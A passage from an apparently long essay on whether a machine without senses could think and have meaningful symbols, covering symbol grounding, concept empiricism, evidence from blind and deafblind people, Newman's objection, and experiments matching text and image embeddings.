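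Language connects a system without senses to particular things. Someone who has read that Obama is from Hawaii can think about Obama without having met him, because the name reached the reader through a chain of people that began with Obama. Chalmers sees no reason why the same chain should fail for a machine. The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed in 1990, is the question of how symbols could get any meaning without some such connection.

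Chalmers's debate slides, *Do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023), give redness and riding a bike as two examples of what remains out of reach without senses. For redness, he relies on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black and white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but she still gains a new concept when she walks out and sees something red. It is less clear whether she can then answer any question she could not answer before. Chalmers doubts that an ideal reasoner could, and he similarly claims that sensing need not improve models' performance on other tasks.

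### The case that concepts are stored perception

Chalmers discusses concept empiricism only briefly, and its defenders have made a fuller case for it. In *Perceptual Symbol Systems* (1999), the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou proposed a mechanism by which concepts could form from perception. When someone looks at a car, neurons in the visual system respond to its shape and colour, and other neurons record part of that pattern of activity. After the person has seen many cars, the stored patterns form what Barsalou called a simulator, which can partly re-create the original activity when no car is present. On this account, having the concept of a car means being able to run such simulations.

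Barsalou's simulators are more flexible than mental photographs. Attention can pick out one part of an experience, such as a car's wheels, and store it separately. People can then combine the parts in new ways, so they can think of a purple car they have never seen. Barsalou also tried to explain abstract concepts such as truth. A person who hears that there is a balloon above a cloud simulates the scene, looks up, and compares the simulation with what they see. Barsalou thought the concept of truth grows out of the experience of finding that they match. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued similarly in *Furnishing the Mind* that concepts are perceptual memories that people can call into working memory to stand for a category.

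This theory makes predictions that a purely symbolic one does not obviously make. In 2003, Diane Pecher, René Zeelenberg and Barsalou found that people were quicker to confirm that a blender is loud after confirming that leaves rustle than after confirming that cranberries are tart, so staying with one sense seems to save a little time. Brain imaging also supports the theory. According to *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex*, remembering the colour of a rose activates visual regions that people also use to perceive colour, and the classic patients who lost their knowledge of object colours had damage in and around those regions.

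But a listener might understand the word "rose" first and only then picture one, which would make the visual activity a by-product. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* reports the objection that much of the evidence is correlational. The evidence from patients is harder to dismiss this way, but their injuries usually extended beyond the colour regions, and "rose" is an easy concept for the theory to explain. Chalmers describes the current consensus as being that modal and amodal representations both play central roles in human thought, with the evidence on mathematics strongly favouring amodal ones. He adds that Barsalou himself allows that an AI system might have amodal concepts.

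George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez took up the hard case, mathematics, in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). They start from the ability, already present in infants, to tell small numbers of objects apart. On their account, people extend this ability by metaphor, which means using the structure of one domain to reason about another. People understand addition as putting two piles together, and since the order does not matter, a + b equals b + a. Piles do not explain negative numbers, so people switch to walking along a path, where zero is the starting point and the negative numbers lie behind it. Multiplying by −1 then becomes a half turn about the starting point. Two quarter turns make a half turn, so a quarter turn can serve as *i*, the number whose square is −1. They trace even infinity to bodily experience, because people picture an endless process as if it had a last step, as walks and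 meals do.

This convincingly describes the way many people learn mathematics, and it may explain why mathematicians chose the axioms they did. But a program can derive *i*² = −1 from those axioms without ever rotating anything, so a machine that is given human mathematics benefits from the metaphors without a body. Lakoff and Núñez give more reason to doubt that a machine without human mathematics would arrive at the same mathematics, or at any that people would find interesting.

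### From conceivable to buildable

Chalmers uses "possible" in its widest sense. Even a perpetual motion machine is possible in this sense, because the laws of physics could have been different, though no engineer can build one. His argument shows that thinking without senses is possible in the same way, but not that anyone could build a machine that does it. It also doesn't show how much computation a pure thinker would need, or how far it could get beyond primes.

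In the thought experiment, the machine also already has the concepts of number and proof, with no account of where they came from. A real system would have to get them from somewhere, and Chalmers himself thinks it very likely that a human born with no working senses would never develop the ability to think.

But the proposal may not need his conclusion. Suppose concept empiricism is true of all thinking and a machine without senses can only schmink. If schminking produces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could still check and use it. Good and Bostrom define superintelligence by performance, so the proof would count whether the machine thinks or schminks. The dispute over thinking matters a great deal for whether the machine understands anything, but much less for what it can do.

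### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan, who imagined the money-making agent on the internet, agree with the critics that intelligence needs grounding, by which they mean that symbols get consistent values from something outside the symbols. But they deny that intelligence needs a body.

Ma and Narayanan argue that three of their four components of intelligence depend on grounding. Motivation requires ranking some states as better than others, and they see nothing in symbols alone that could provide the ranking. Understanding causes requires acting in an environment that responds consistently. Learning from experience requires both the ranking and the environment. The fourth component, prediction, doesn't depend on grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. The environment doesn't have to be physical, and Ma and Narayanan cite programs that became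 superhuman at chess and Go by trial and error in a digital one.

The paper's examples contain little grounding, which weakens its argument. A chess program ranks positions by whether they lead to checkmate, using a rule that someone wrote down in symbols. If a written rule is enough, a proof checker can ground a theorem prover, and a machine with no data from the world could meet the requirement. Elsewhere the paper calls for rewards that reflect real-world utility, which a win at chess hardly does. The paper therefore argues more convincingly that a body is unnecessary than that any particular contact with the world is necessary.

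They also concede that, although a system could in theory learn from images and sound how objects fall and collide, having a body would make this so much easier that it "may be the only tractable way". Similarly, they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems because a consistent simulated world is hard to build.

Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, explains why arguments for embodiment often prove less than their supporters think. He separates what enables a mind to think from what limits the thoughts it can have. For example, humans locate a noise using a shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears. It doesn't follow that every possible mind needs ears, or that humans can only think about what such shortcuts reveal.

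Wolfendale's favourite example comes from geometry. The mathematician Stephen Smale proved in the 1950s that a sphere can turn inside out without creasing if its surface can pass through itself. No physical ball can do this, and at first nobody could picture how it would happen. Several mathematicians worked out a way together, and one of them, Bernard Morin, was blind. Wolfendale concludes that people with different senses can think about the same abstract object, and he sees no reason why aliens or AIs could not do so too.

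The example supports Wolfendale on abstract objects, though the mathematicians all had bodies and had learned about ordinary spheres by seeing or touching them. He thinks artificial and even virtual bodies could do what biological bodies do, including giving a mind an immediate, practical grasp of its surroundings, but he doesn't advocate a mind without any body. He leaves open how many of a body's functions a system could do without.

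### What people born blind know about colour and animals

People who lack a sense provide some evidence about whether actual minds need senses to think. John Locke thought a man born blind could learn to say that marigolds are yellow and still suppose that "yellow" was the name of their texture.

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and asked them to sort the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group had put the two in the same pile, and then correlated the groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean the two groups ranked all the pairs in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

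| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How consistently sighted people named their piles |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The last column is an index that rises when people use fewer words and agree on them. Blind people did worst on colour. If they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on it, because "white" is a much easier label than any description of a sloth's shape. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. For example, they can infer that a crow has feathers and wings because it is a bird. This method fails for colour because a swan, a sheep and a polar bear are all white but have little else in common.

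The mistakes fit this explanation. Half of the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. When asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich differed most in shape from the other two, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes gave more accurate answers than sight. Sharks' scales are too fine to see easily, and 55% of the blind participants said that sharks have them, compared with 20% of the sighted.

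Another possible explanation for the poor results on colour is that people seldom mention the colours of animals, so a blind person has little to remember. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, but Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) published a reply titled *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition of typical animal colors*. If they are right, the gap comes from what people talk about, and more explicit descriptions would help to close it.

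Blind people also know how colour works, which Locke did not expect. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked blind and sighted adults what colour something was, why, and how likely two examples of it were to share a colour. Some blind participants gave the wrong colour but a sensible reason for it, such as that polar bears are black to absorb heat and stay warm (Indiana Public Media, *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color*, 2022). Both groups expected natural kinds such as fruit to vary less in colour than manufactured things such as cars, and made similar judgements about invented objects from a remote island.

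In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), Xiaoying Wang, Yanchao Bi and colleagues found that some brain regions support knowledge of colour only in sighted people, while one, in the left anterior temporal lobe, supports it in both blind and sighted people. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, place the sighted-only knowledge in a visual region, the posterior fusiform gyrus. Sighted people thus seem to store the colour of a rose in two forms, one derived from seeing roses and one that needs no sight. Barsalou's theory describes the first form well, but blind people manage with only the second.

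That second store is still incomplete. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, as sighted people do, but less strongly. Blind people must have learned the association without seeing the colours, and sight apparently strengthens it.

### Blind mathematicians

Mathematics is a more direct test of the proposal than animals are, because a machine of symbols would presumably start there. Many mathematicians say they think in pictures, and schoolteachers rely on diagrams and counting on fingers, so one might expect blindness to make mathematics much harder.

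Brain evidence suggests that thinking does not require senses. Medical Xpress (2016) published the abstract of an experiment in which 17 people blind from birth and 19 blindfolded sighted people solved equations such as 27 − 12 = x in a scanner and, for comparison, did a task with sentences. In both groups, the same frontal and parietal regions were more active for the equations than for the sentences. In the blind group, the visual cortex was also active during the equations, and its activity rose with their difficulty.

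Amalric, Denghien and Dehaene (2018), in *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development*, ran a similar study of blind professional mathematicians, who judged whether spoken mathematical statements were true. The usual network for advanced mathematics was active in them too, again with extra activity in the visual cortex. But there were only three of them, and only one had been blind from birth. The other two lost their sight in childhood and may have kept some visual imagery, as Amalric and colleagues point out. Morin and Euler, who often appear in lists of great blind mathematicians, are even weaker evidence, because Morin could see until he was about six and Euler, according to Nautilus' *Why Blind People Are Better at Math*, was blind only for the last 17 years of his life.

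Blind children did as well as sighted children or better at counting, mental arithmetic and finding the midpoint between two numbers, according to the review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*. They were also less likely to count on their fingers, which is a problem for the view that arithmetic has to begin with finger counting. Sighted people tend to arrange numbers mentally in space, and *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* reports that losing sight early can change this arrangement. The two findings are compatible, since a child can have an unusual mental number line and still add correctly.

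None of this shows that people can learn numbers without any senses. A blind child can feel three beads and hear three knocks, so Lakoff and Núñez could reply that touch and hearing supply the experience of piles and paths.

### Children who cannot move, and the deafblind

If thinking grew out of acting on objects, children who could hardly act from infancy should think much less well. Spinal muscular atrophy is a useful test because it weakens the muscles but largely spares the parts of the brain used for thinking. Children with the more severe forms never walk unaided. *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (Alexander von Gontard and colleagues, 2002) reports an average IQ of about 110 for 96 young people with the condition, compared with 107 for their healthy siblings and 104 for unrelated children.

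This is strong evidence against the idea that a normal range of movement is necessary. It is weaker evidence against the need for embodiment in general, because these children can see, hear and feel, and they can ask someone to pass a cup and watch what happens to it. The sample also included children with milder cases, who do learn to walk.

Deafblind people lack the two senses that normally supply most information. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing to an illness at 19 months. When Keller was six, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived and began spelling words into her hand. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904, and in those years she learned nearly everything she knew about history, philosophy and literature as letters, by touch. This makes her the nearest human equivalent of Chalmers's thinker with language, but the match is not close, because she could smell, taste and feel,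 and she had begun to talk before she fell ill.

Keller's memoirs also contain a remark that is hard to reconcile with Avicenna's claim that the floating man would affirm his own existence. Before her teacher came, she wrote, "I did not know that I am". She had far more sensation than the floating man, yet by her own account she did not affirm her existence. Her adult memory of being five is weak evidence, as is Avicenna's confidence about an imagined man.

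The Soviet psychologist Alexander Meshcheryakov tried to teach deafblind children systematically at a school that opened in 1963 in Zagorsk, near Moscow. He taught them everyday actions before any language. A teacher would hold a child's hand around a spoon, guide it to the child's mouth, and ease off as soon as the child began to move it alone. The actions turned into gestures, such as a spooning motion to ask for food, and the teachers later replaced the gestures with finger-spelled words. Four of the pupils graduated in psychology from Moscow State University in 1977, and one of them, Alexander Suvorov, later earned a doctorate.

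The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov presented the four as proof that practical activity with other people can create a mind where there had been none. Critics later pointed out that the four had not been deafblind from birth. Suvorov, for example, could see until he was about three and hear until he was about nine. The school does show that people can reach university-level work when almost all of their later learning comes through touch. Its method is also evidence for the embodiment view, at least about children, since Meshcheryakov thought that words would mean nothing to a child who had not first learned to do things.

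All of these people had some senses. The blind could hear and touch, the children with weak muscles could see, and Keller and the Zagorsk pupils had touch, smell and the feeling of their own bodies. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked every sense from birth. The evidence shows that no single sense tested is essential to abstract thought, but having at least one of them may be. Even a human without any senses couldn't easily settle the matter for machines, because a brain that received no signals would probably fail to develop for biological reasons, whereas a computer doesn't need stimulation to keep its circuits intact.

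## Can relations among symbols settle what the symbols are about?

When the word "water" first made sense to Helen Keller, her teacher was spelling it into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A machine that had only symbols could connect the word only to other symbols. It could record that rain is water, that water is wet and that wet things dry in the sun, and keep adding such links indefinitely. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any number of these links would be enough for its symbols to be about water in particular.

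### A dictionary for a reader who knows no words

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. If the person already speaks another language, Harnad thinks this would be difficult but not hopeless, because people who decipher ancient scripts do something similar, relying on their first language and their knowledge of the world. If the person has no first language, looking up one string of marks leads only to more marks. Harnad thinks a purely symbolic program is in this second position, and that any meaning people find in its output, as in a book, is in their own heads.

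Not every word has to get its meaning from outside the dictionary. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that the regress from one definition to the next stops if the reader already knows enough of the defining words, and examines how many that would take. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2016), Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues estimated that about 1% of a dictionary's words would be enough to define all the rest.

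Harnad proposed connecting those first words to sensory input. A system would keep copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, then filter them down to the features that reliably distinguish a horse from a mule or a donkey. It could attach the word "horse" to the result, then learn "zebra" from a description, as a horse with stripes. Connecting a symbol system to the world in the right way is nearly the whole problem, he argued, so engineers who built the system first and planned to connect it afterwards would still have most of the problem to solve.

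John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is a related argument, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Searle concludes that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. But as Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's criticism applies to neural networks as well as symbolic programs. Harnad criticized only symbolic programs, and hoped that neural networks would be part of the solution.

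### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They imagine two people, stranded on separate islands, who exchange text messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen either island, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the people itself.

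Small talk goes well. When the person describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, the octopus can get away with congratulating her. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to defend herself with only some sticks. The octopus does not know what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot work out an answer.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent is usually about something outside language. The octopus in their thought experiment receives only the expressions. They conclude that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn meaning.

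Bender and Koller also put a version of the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless answers. Later text-only models give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the thought experiment, because the octopus had only two people's chat to learn from, while the models were trained on text that included survival guides. The octopus's ability to help with the bear depends largely on how much text it has seen, but that is a separate question from whether it means anything by "bear". The answer to that depends on what meaning is, and on Bender and Koller's definition no amount of text would be enough.

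### Newman's objection

Their definition more or less settles the question in advance, but an older argument from the philosophy of science reaches a similar conclusion without that definition.

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people perceive only the effects of physical things and can therefore know only the structure of the physical world. They can know the pattern of relations among those things, but not what the things are. The mathematician Max Newman replied in 1928 that someone who knew only this structure would know almost nothing about the physical world.

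Suppose a teapot, a salt pot and a pepper pot stand on a table, and the two small pots are the same size. Someone looking at them receives three statements with unfamiliar nouns:

- The dap is smaller than the fep.
- The wug is smaller than the fep.
- The dap and the wug are the same size.

There are six ways to assign three names to three things. The fep has to be the teapot, which leaves two ways, because the dap could be the salt or the pepper. Swapping the names "dap" and "wug" leaves every statement true, and more statements about size would not help. Saying that the dap is to the left of the wug would help, because only one of the two small pots is to the left of the other. If the salt is on the left, the dap is the salt.

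In this example relations among the words do settle what the words are about, but only because the person could see the table and already knew what "smaller than" and "left of" mean. Newman's objection applies when the relation words are as unfamiliar as the nouns. The statements then say that the dap and the wug each have relation R to the fep, that they have relation S to each other, and that the dap has relation L to the wug. The fep can now be the salt pot, as long as R is a relation that the teapot and the pepper pot have to the salt pot and that nothing else has to anything. English has no word for this relation, but in mathematics a relation is just a list of pairs, and any such list counts. All six ways of assigning the names therefore work again, and so would any other three things. The statements now establish only that there are three things, and adding more statements with more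 unknown relations would not help.

Russell conceded the point in a letter to Newman. He wrote that he had not really meant that nothing is known about the physical world except its structure, and that he had been assuming some relations carry over from what people perceive to what they don't. That assumption again relies on a link to the senses, though a thin one. David Lewis later suggested solving the problem by counting only natural relations, such as being heavier than, and excluding lists of pairs that someone has made up to fit. This may well be right, but it means that something other than the symbols determines which relations count.

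### What can be proved about text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), William Merrill, Yoav Goldberg, Roy Schwartz and Noah Smith try to prove how much meaning a system could get from text. They consider assertions, which are places where a text indicates that two expressions have the same value. Programmers often write these into code. The researchers generously assume that a system can always find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any context. The system then has to represent each expression so that those with the same meaning have matching representations.

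If every expression keeps the same value wherever it occurs, the system can list all expressions in a fixed order and represent each one by the first on the list that has the same value. If "7" comes before "5+2" and "3+4", it represents all three as "7".

The method breaks down when values depend on context, as with a variable in a program or the word "she". Merrill and colleagues prove that no single procedure then works for every language of this kind. A procedure that finishes makes only finitely many queries, and two languages can match on all of them but differ in a context that none of the queries covered.

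This result rules out a perfect method for a whole class of possible languages, some of them very contrived. It doesn't show that a system would fail at English or Python. People also learn from a finite number of examples, and an almost perfect method would be enough for most purposes.

The second result is more encouraging. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (2022), Merrill, Alex Warstadt and Tal Linzen ask whether it can be inferred from word statistics which sentences logically follow from which. They assume a model that has learned the exact probability of every text, and writers who are truthful, informative and concise. After saying that Rex is a poodle, such a writer is unlikely to add that Rex is a dog, because that would be as redundant as saying "Rex is a dog" twice. So one sentence entails another if the second is as unlikely after the first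 as it is after itself, and anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check this.

Real writers do waste words. When Merrill and colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models in 2024, it detected entailment well above chance, but in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. They suggest that the theory doesn't account for how often people state a consequence to explain something. So the statistics of text do carry information about what follows from what, though not in the way the original proof described.

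Neither result answers Newman's objection. The 2021 method connects "5+2" to "7", not to seven apples. Entailments are also relations among sentences. Hilary Putnam showed that all the names and predicates of a language can be systematically reinterpreted, so that "cat" refers to cherries in some situations, without changing which sentences are true. A model could therefore get every entailment right without this settling what the sentences are about.

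### Where the missing link could come from

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022) that most of meaning doesn't need a link to things. They hold that a concept gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts in the same mind. People use "unicorn" meaningfully although there are no unicorns, and nobody can point at justice. On this view, if a model's internal states for "justice", "court" and "fair" are related in much the way a person's are, the model has at least part of what the person means.

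This makes Newman's objection much weaker, since he showed only that structure fails to pick out particular things. But it also implies that the dap and the wug have the same meaning before anyone mentions left and right, because they have the same role, even though one is salt and the other is pepper. Piantadosi and Hill could reply that a real vocabulary has so many relations that few words share exactly the same role.

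Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that human concepts get their roles from sensing, acting and being accountable to other people for what we say, so copying the pattern of relations among concepts does not reproduce their meaning. This nearly assumes what they want to prove. Chalmers's pure thinker, for example, would have to get the meanings of its concepts without sensing, and nobody has shown that it couldn't.

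Other philosophers accept that relations don't fix reference and say that history fixes it. Saul Kripke observed that most people who have heard of Giuseppe Peano can say only that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind actually found first. That description fits Dedekind, but they still refer to Peano when they use his name, because a chain of speakers connects them to him, as in Chalmers's Obama example. Matthew Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to machines in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). A model's inputs are only strings, but the people who wrote them were referring to things, and this history may be enough for the model's words to refer too.

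Kripke also required the hearer to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Someone who names a pet aardvark Napoleon doesn't intend this, and so starts a new chain. This condition may be a problem for language models, because it is unclear whether they have such intentions or whether training them to continue human text is an adequate substitute. The account also doesn't explain how a machine that never receives human text could refer to anything, since symbols it invented would have no history to inherit.

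In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière look to training for what connects a language model's embeddings, also called vectors, to the world. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and treat the referential kind, which picks out particular things, as central. On their view, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because they evolved to pump it. Training can create such functions. Suppose people rate a model's answers, and training strengthens whatever produced the good ones. An internal state that tracks whether a city is in France may survive because it tracks that. It would then have a function that involves France, even though the model has never seen a city. Mollo and Millière think that learning to predict text might be enough on its own in some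 limited domains. One difficulty with relying on ratings is that raters reward answers that look right to them, so the state's function could be to please raters.

Floridi and colleagues reject all of these replies. They use category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes things by the arrows between them, to compare two routes from a question to claims about the world. On the human route, a person consults reliable texts and draws a set of conclusions. On the model's route, the person writes a prompt, the model produces a string, and the person interprets the string to get a second set of conclusions. The model succeeds if the second set lies inside the first. One of their examples of failure is Air Canada's chatbot, which told a customer that he could apply for a refund after his flight, although the airline's policy required him to apply beforehand.

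Floridi and colleagues draw a diagram in which an arrow labelled "experience" connects people directly to the world, and no such arrow starts from the model. They conclude that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem, rather than solving it, by using content that people have already grounded. A model learns that people say Paris is the capital of France without learning that it is.

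The mathematics makes the comparison precise but doesn't prove the conclusion, which depends on the paper's choice of where to draw the arrows. The paper also denies that cameras and robot sensors would help much, because a system with sensors still processes digital representations of the world. By that standard, adding sight to a symbolic machine wouldn't ground it either, so the argument doesn't support perception in particular. The brain also receives only nerve signals from the eye.

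It may also be enough to work around the grounding problem. Harnad writes in *Language Writ Large* (2024) that mathematical symbols get their meanings from the grounded minds of the people who use them, while a machine that manipulates the symbols has only rules based on their shapes. Even if he is right, mathematicians can still use a theorem prover's proofs. Relying on people for meaning is a more serious limitation when nobody has written down the content the machine needs.

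### Matching words to pictures without a key

Newman could choose any relation that suited him, but nobody chose the relations in two trained networks to fit each other. A network trained on text gives a similarity for every pair of words, and a network trained on images gives one for every pair of pictures. Researchers can therefore repeat the exercise with the dap and the wug on a larger scale, by hiding which word belongs to which picture and testing whether they can work out the matches from the similarities.

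In *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, Roads and Love (2019) built one system of concepts from 840 billion tokens of web text and another from about 9 million photographs. "Cat" and "dog" are close in the first because people write about them in similar ways, and in the second because they appear in photographs with similar things. Roads and Love paired the words with the image concepts in many different ways, some nearly right and some mostly wrong, and measured how well the similarities in the two systems agreed under each pairing. They then calculated the correlation between this agreement and the number of correct pairs. A correlation of 1 would mean that pairings with more correct pairs always agreed better.

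| Number of concepts | Correlation between agreement and correct pairs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 0.98 |

Matching gets more reliable as the vocabulary grows, because each concept has more relations that distinguish it from the others. Two concepts alone could not be told apart, because their only relation is their similarity to each other, which is the same in both directions. Mistaken pairings also reduced the agreement less when they confused similar concepts. Among birds, fruits and musical instruments, swapping two concepts of the same kind reduced it by 0.16% on average, while swapping two of different kinds reduced it by 1.31%. Adding a third system, built from sound recordings, made the right pairing stand out more, especially when there were few concepts.

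Roads and Love knew the right answers and used them to score pairings. They did not search for the best pairing, and 300 concepts allow about 10^614 of them. Most of their results also relied on labels for what each photograph contained. People had supplied many of these labels, so human language had already shaped the image system. However, a further test using a network that had learned from pixels alone also found fairly good agreement.

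In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) took ten everyday categories, such as cats, trucks and ships. For each category, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of the pictures and, separately, a language model's embeddings of sentences naming the category. Of the 3,628,800 ways to pair the ten words with the ten groups of pictures, they searched for the one that made the distances between the language averages most similar to the distances between the picture averages.

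A random pairing gets 10% right on average. Most of the vision models did better. The best was DINOv2, which had learned from images without captions and got 80% right on one collection of pictures and 100% on another. Accuracy depended heavily on finding the best pairing. When Schnaus and colleagues compared search methods on one ten-category problem, the two that always found the best pairing got everything right, while three that rarely or never found it got between 18.5% and 38% right.

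People had helped in these experiments by sorting the pictures into categories beforehand. When a program had to group the pictures itself, the best system labelled 51% of them correctly, still five times chance. For larger sets, Schnaus and colleagues used the known answers to select categories that the two kinds of model represent similarly. Many of these sets matched well up to about 40 categories, and then accuracy fell. The researchers don't expect the method to work for arbitrary concepts, since some, like freedom of speech, have no picture, and others may be interchangeable, as the salt and the pepper were.

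Matching one text model to another is easier. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) describes a program that translates between the embeddings of different text models without using any examples of the same text embedded by both. For one pair of models, it ranked the right text first among about 8,000 candidates 99% of the time. Without translation, the right text ranked about halfway down the list on average, as it would by chance.

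Harnad thought that connecting a finished symbol system to the world would be nearly the whole problem. For ten everyday categories, at least, a computer can make that connection by searching. But each of these experiments starts with two finished systems, one of words and one of pictures. A machine with only text would have just the first, and it could not match its words to pictures it never receives. The experiments support the weaker claim that such a machine's words would already be arranged so that someone could attach a camera later without teaching it every word again.

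### Are separately trained models converging?

It is not obvious why the two arrangements should match. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, pictures and text are different shadows of the same world, and the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer ways of representing that world will work for all of them. If the hypothesis is true, a text-only machine might eventually arrive at the same representation of the world as one that sees.

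Huh and colleagues' evidence comes from captioned pictures on Wikipedia. For each picture, a vision model finds the ten most similar pictures, and a language model finds the ten captions most similar to the picture's caption. The score is the proportion of these neighbours that the two lists share. Better language models scored higher with vision models, and the trend was roughly linear. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that convergence could be limited because different senses may carry different information, as touch conveys shape but not colour.

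Two studies from 2026 weaken this evidence considerably. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that on some measures larger networks look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Longer embeddings agree more by chance. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, which raises the score when researchers report only the best match between layers. To correct for these effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which items were matched across the networks and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. Most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The two kinds of model still agreed on which items are neighbours, though not on how far apart the neighbours are.

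*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions even the agreement about neighbours. The original test used only 1,024 pictures. In a collection that small, there may be only one or two other cars to match with a picture of a car, so both models choose those. In a collection of millions, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When Koepke and colleagues searched 15 million items, the overlap for one pair of models fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. Pairs of vision models, or of language models, still shared between 35% and 62% of their neighbours in the larger collections. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail doesn't fully explain the gap. On reasoning and knowledge tests, more recent language models had also stopped following the upward trend.

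Vision and language models thus seem to distinguish the same kinds of things but arrange the details differently. This fits the matching experiments, which worked best for a few broad categories. A text-only model's internal representation therefore probably differs from a vision model's, though the two may be equally useful for many purposes.

Researchers also dispute what any agreement would mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews cases in which separately produced embeddings line up, and suggests that the shared structure could solve the symbol grounding problem without direct links to perception. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) replies that some of the agreement may be spurious, and that convergence provides no criterion for what fixes the content of a representation. Two maps, for example, can agree perfectly without either showing which country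 they depict. Newman would presumably have sided with the second paper.

A limited set of words matched across two models can supply information that the relations among symbols lack. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) studied a text-only model and a model that describes pictures. For each word, they calculated the direction inside each model that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then used 1,446 words to find the rotation that best turned the text-only model's directions into the other model's. To test the rotation, they used "elephant" and "dog", which were not among those words. They took the difference between the text-only model's directions for the two words and rotated it. When they added the result to the other model's processing of a photograph of a dog, that model reported an elephant.

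That model had been trained on pictures and text together, which might explain the result. Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with image classifiers that had never processed any text. They used fewer than 600 category names to find the rotation, and could still steer the classifiers towards categories that were not among those names. But these classifiers had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named, so some of the structure they shared with the text-only model may have come from those people.

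## How much could a system find out by calculation alone?

The networks in those matching experiments had all learned from text or pictures before they were compared. Several mathematical theories begin before any such learning, with an ideal learner that receives a bare string of symbols and has unlimited time to calculate. This learner needs no eyes, ears or body, so the theories are about as favourable to the proposal as a theory could be, but they also help to show where calculation stops being enough.

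### Predicting a string

In the 1960s, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict the next item in any sequence of 0s and 1s. His method treats every computer program that could have printed the sequence so far as a possible explanation, and gives shorter programs more weight. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) sets out the formula:

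M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

Here x is the sequence so far, ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits, and M(x) is the total weight of all the programs that fit x when run on one fixed general-purpose computer. The weight 2^(−ℓ(p)) is the chance of writing program p by tossing a coin for each bit. The learner's probability that the next item is 1 is the total weight of the programs that print x followed by 1, divided by M(x).

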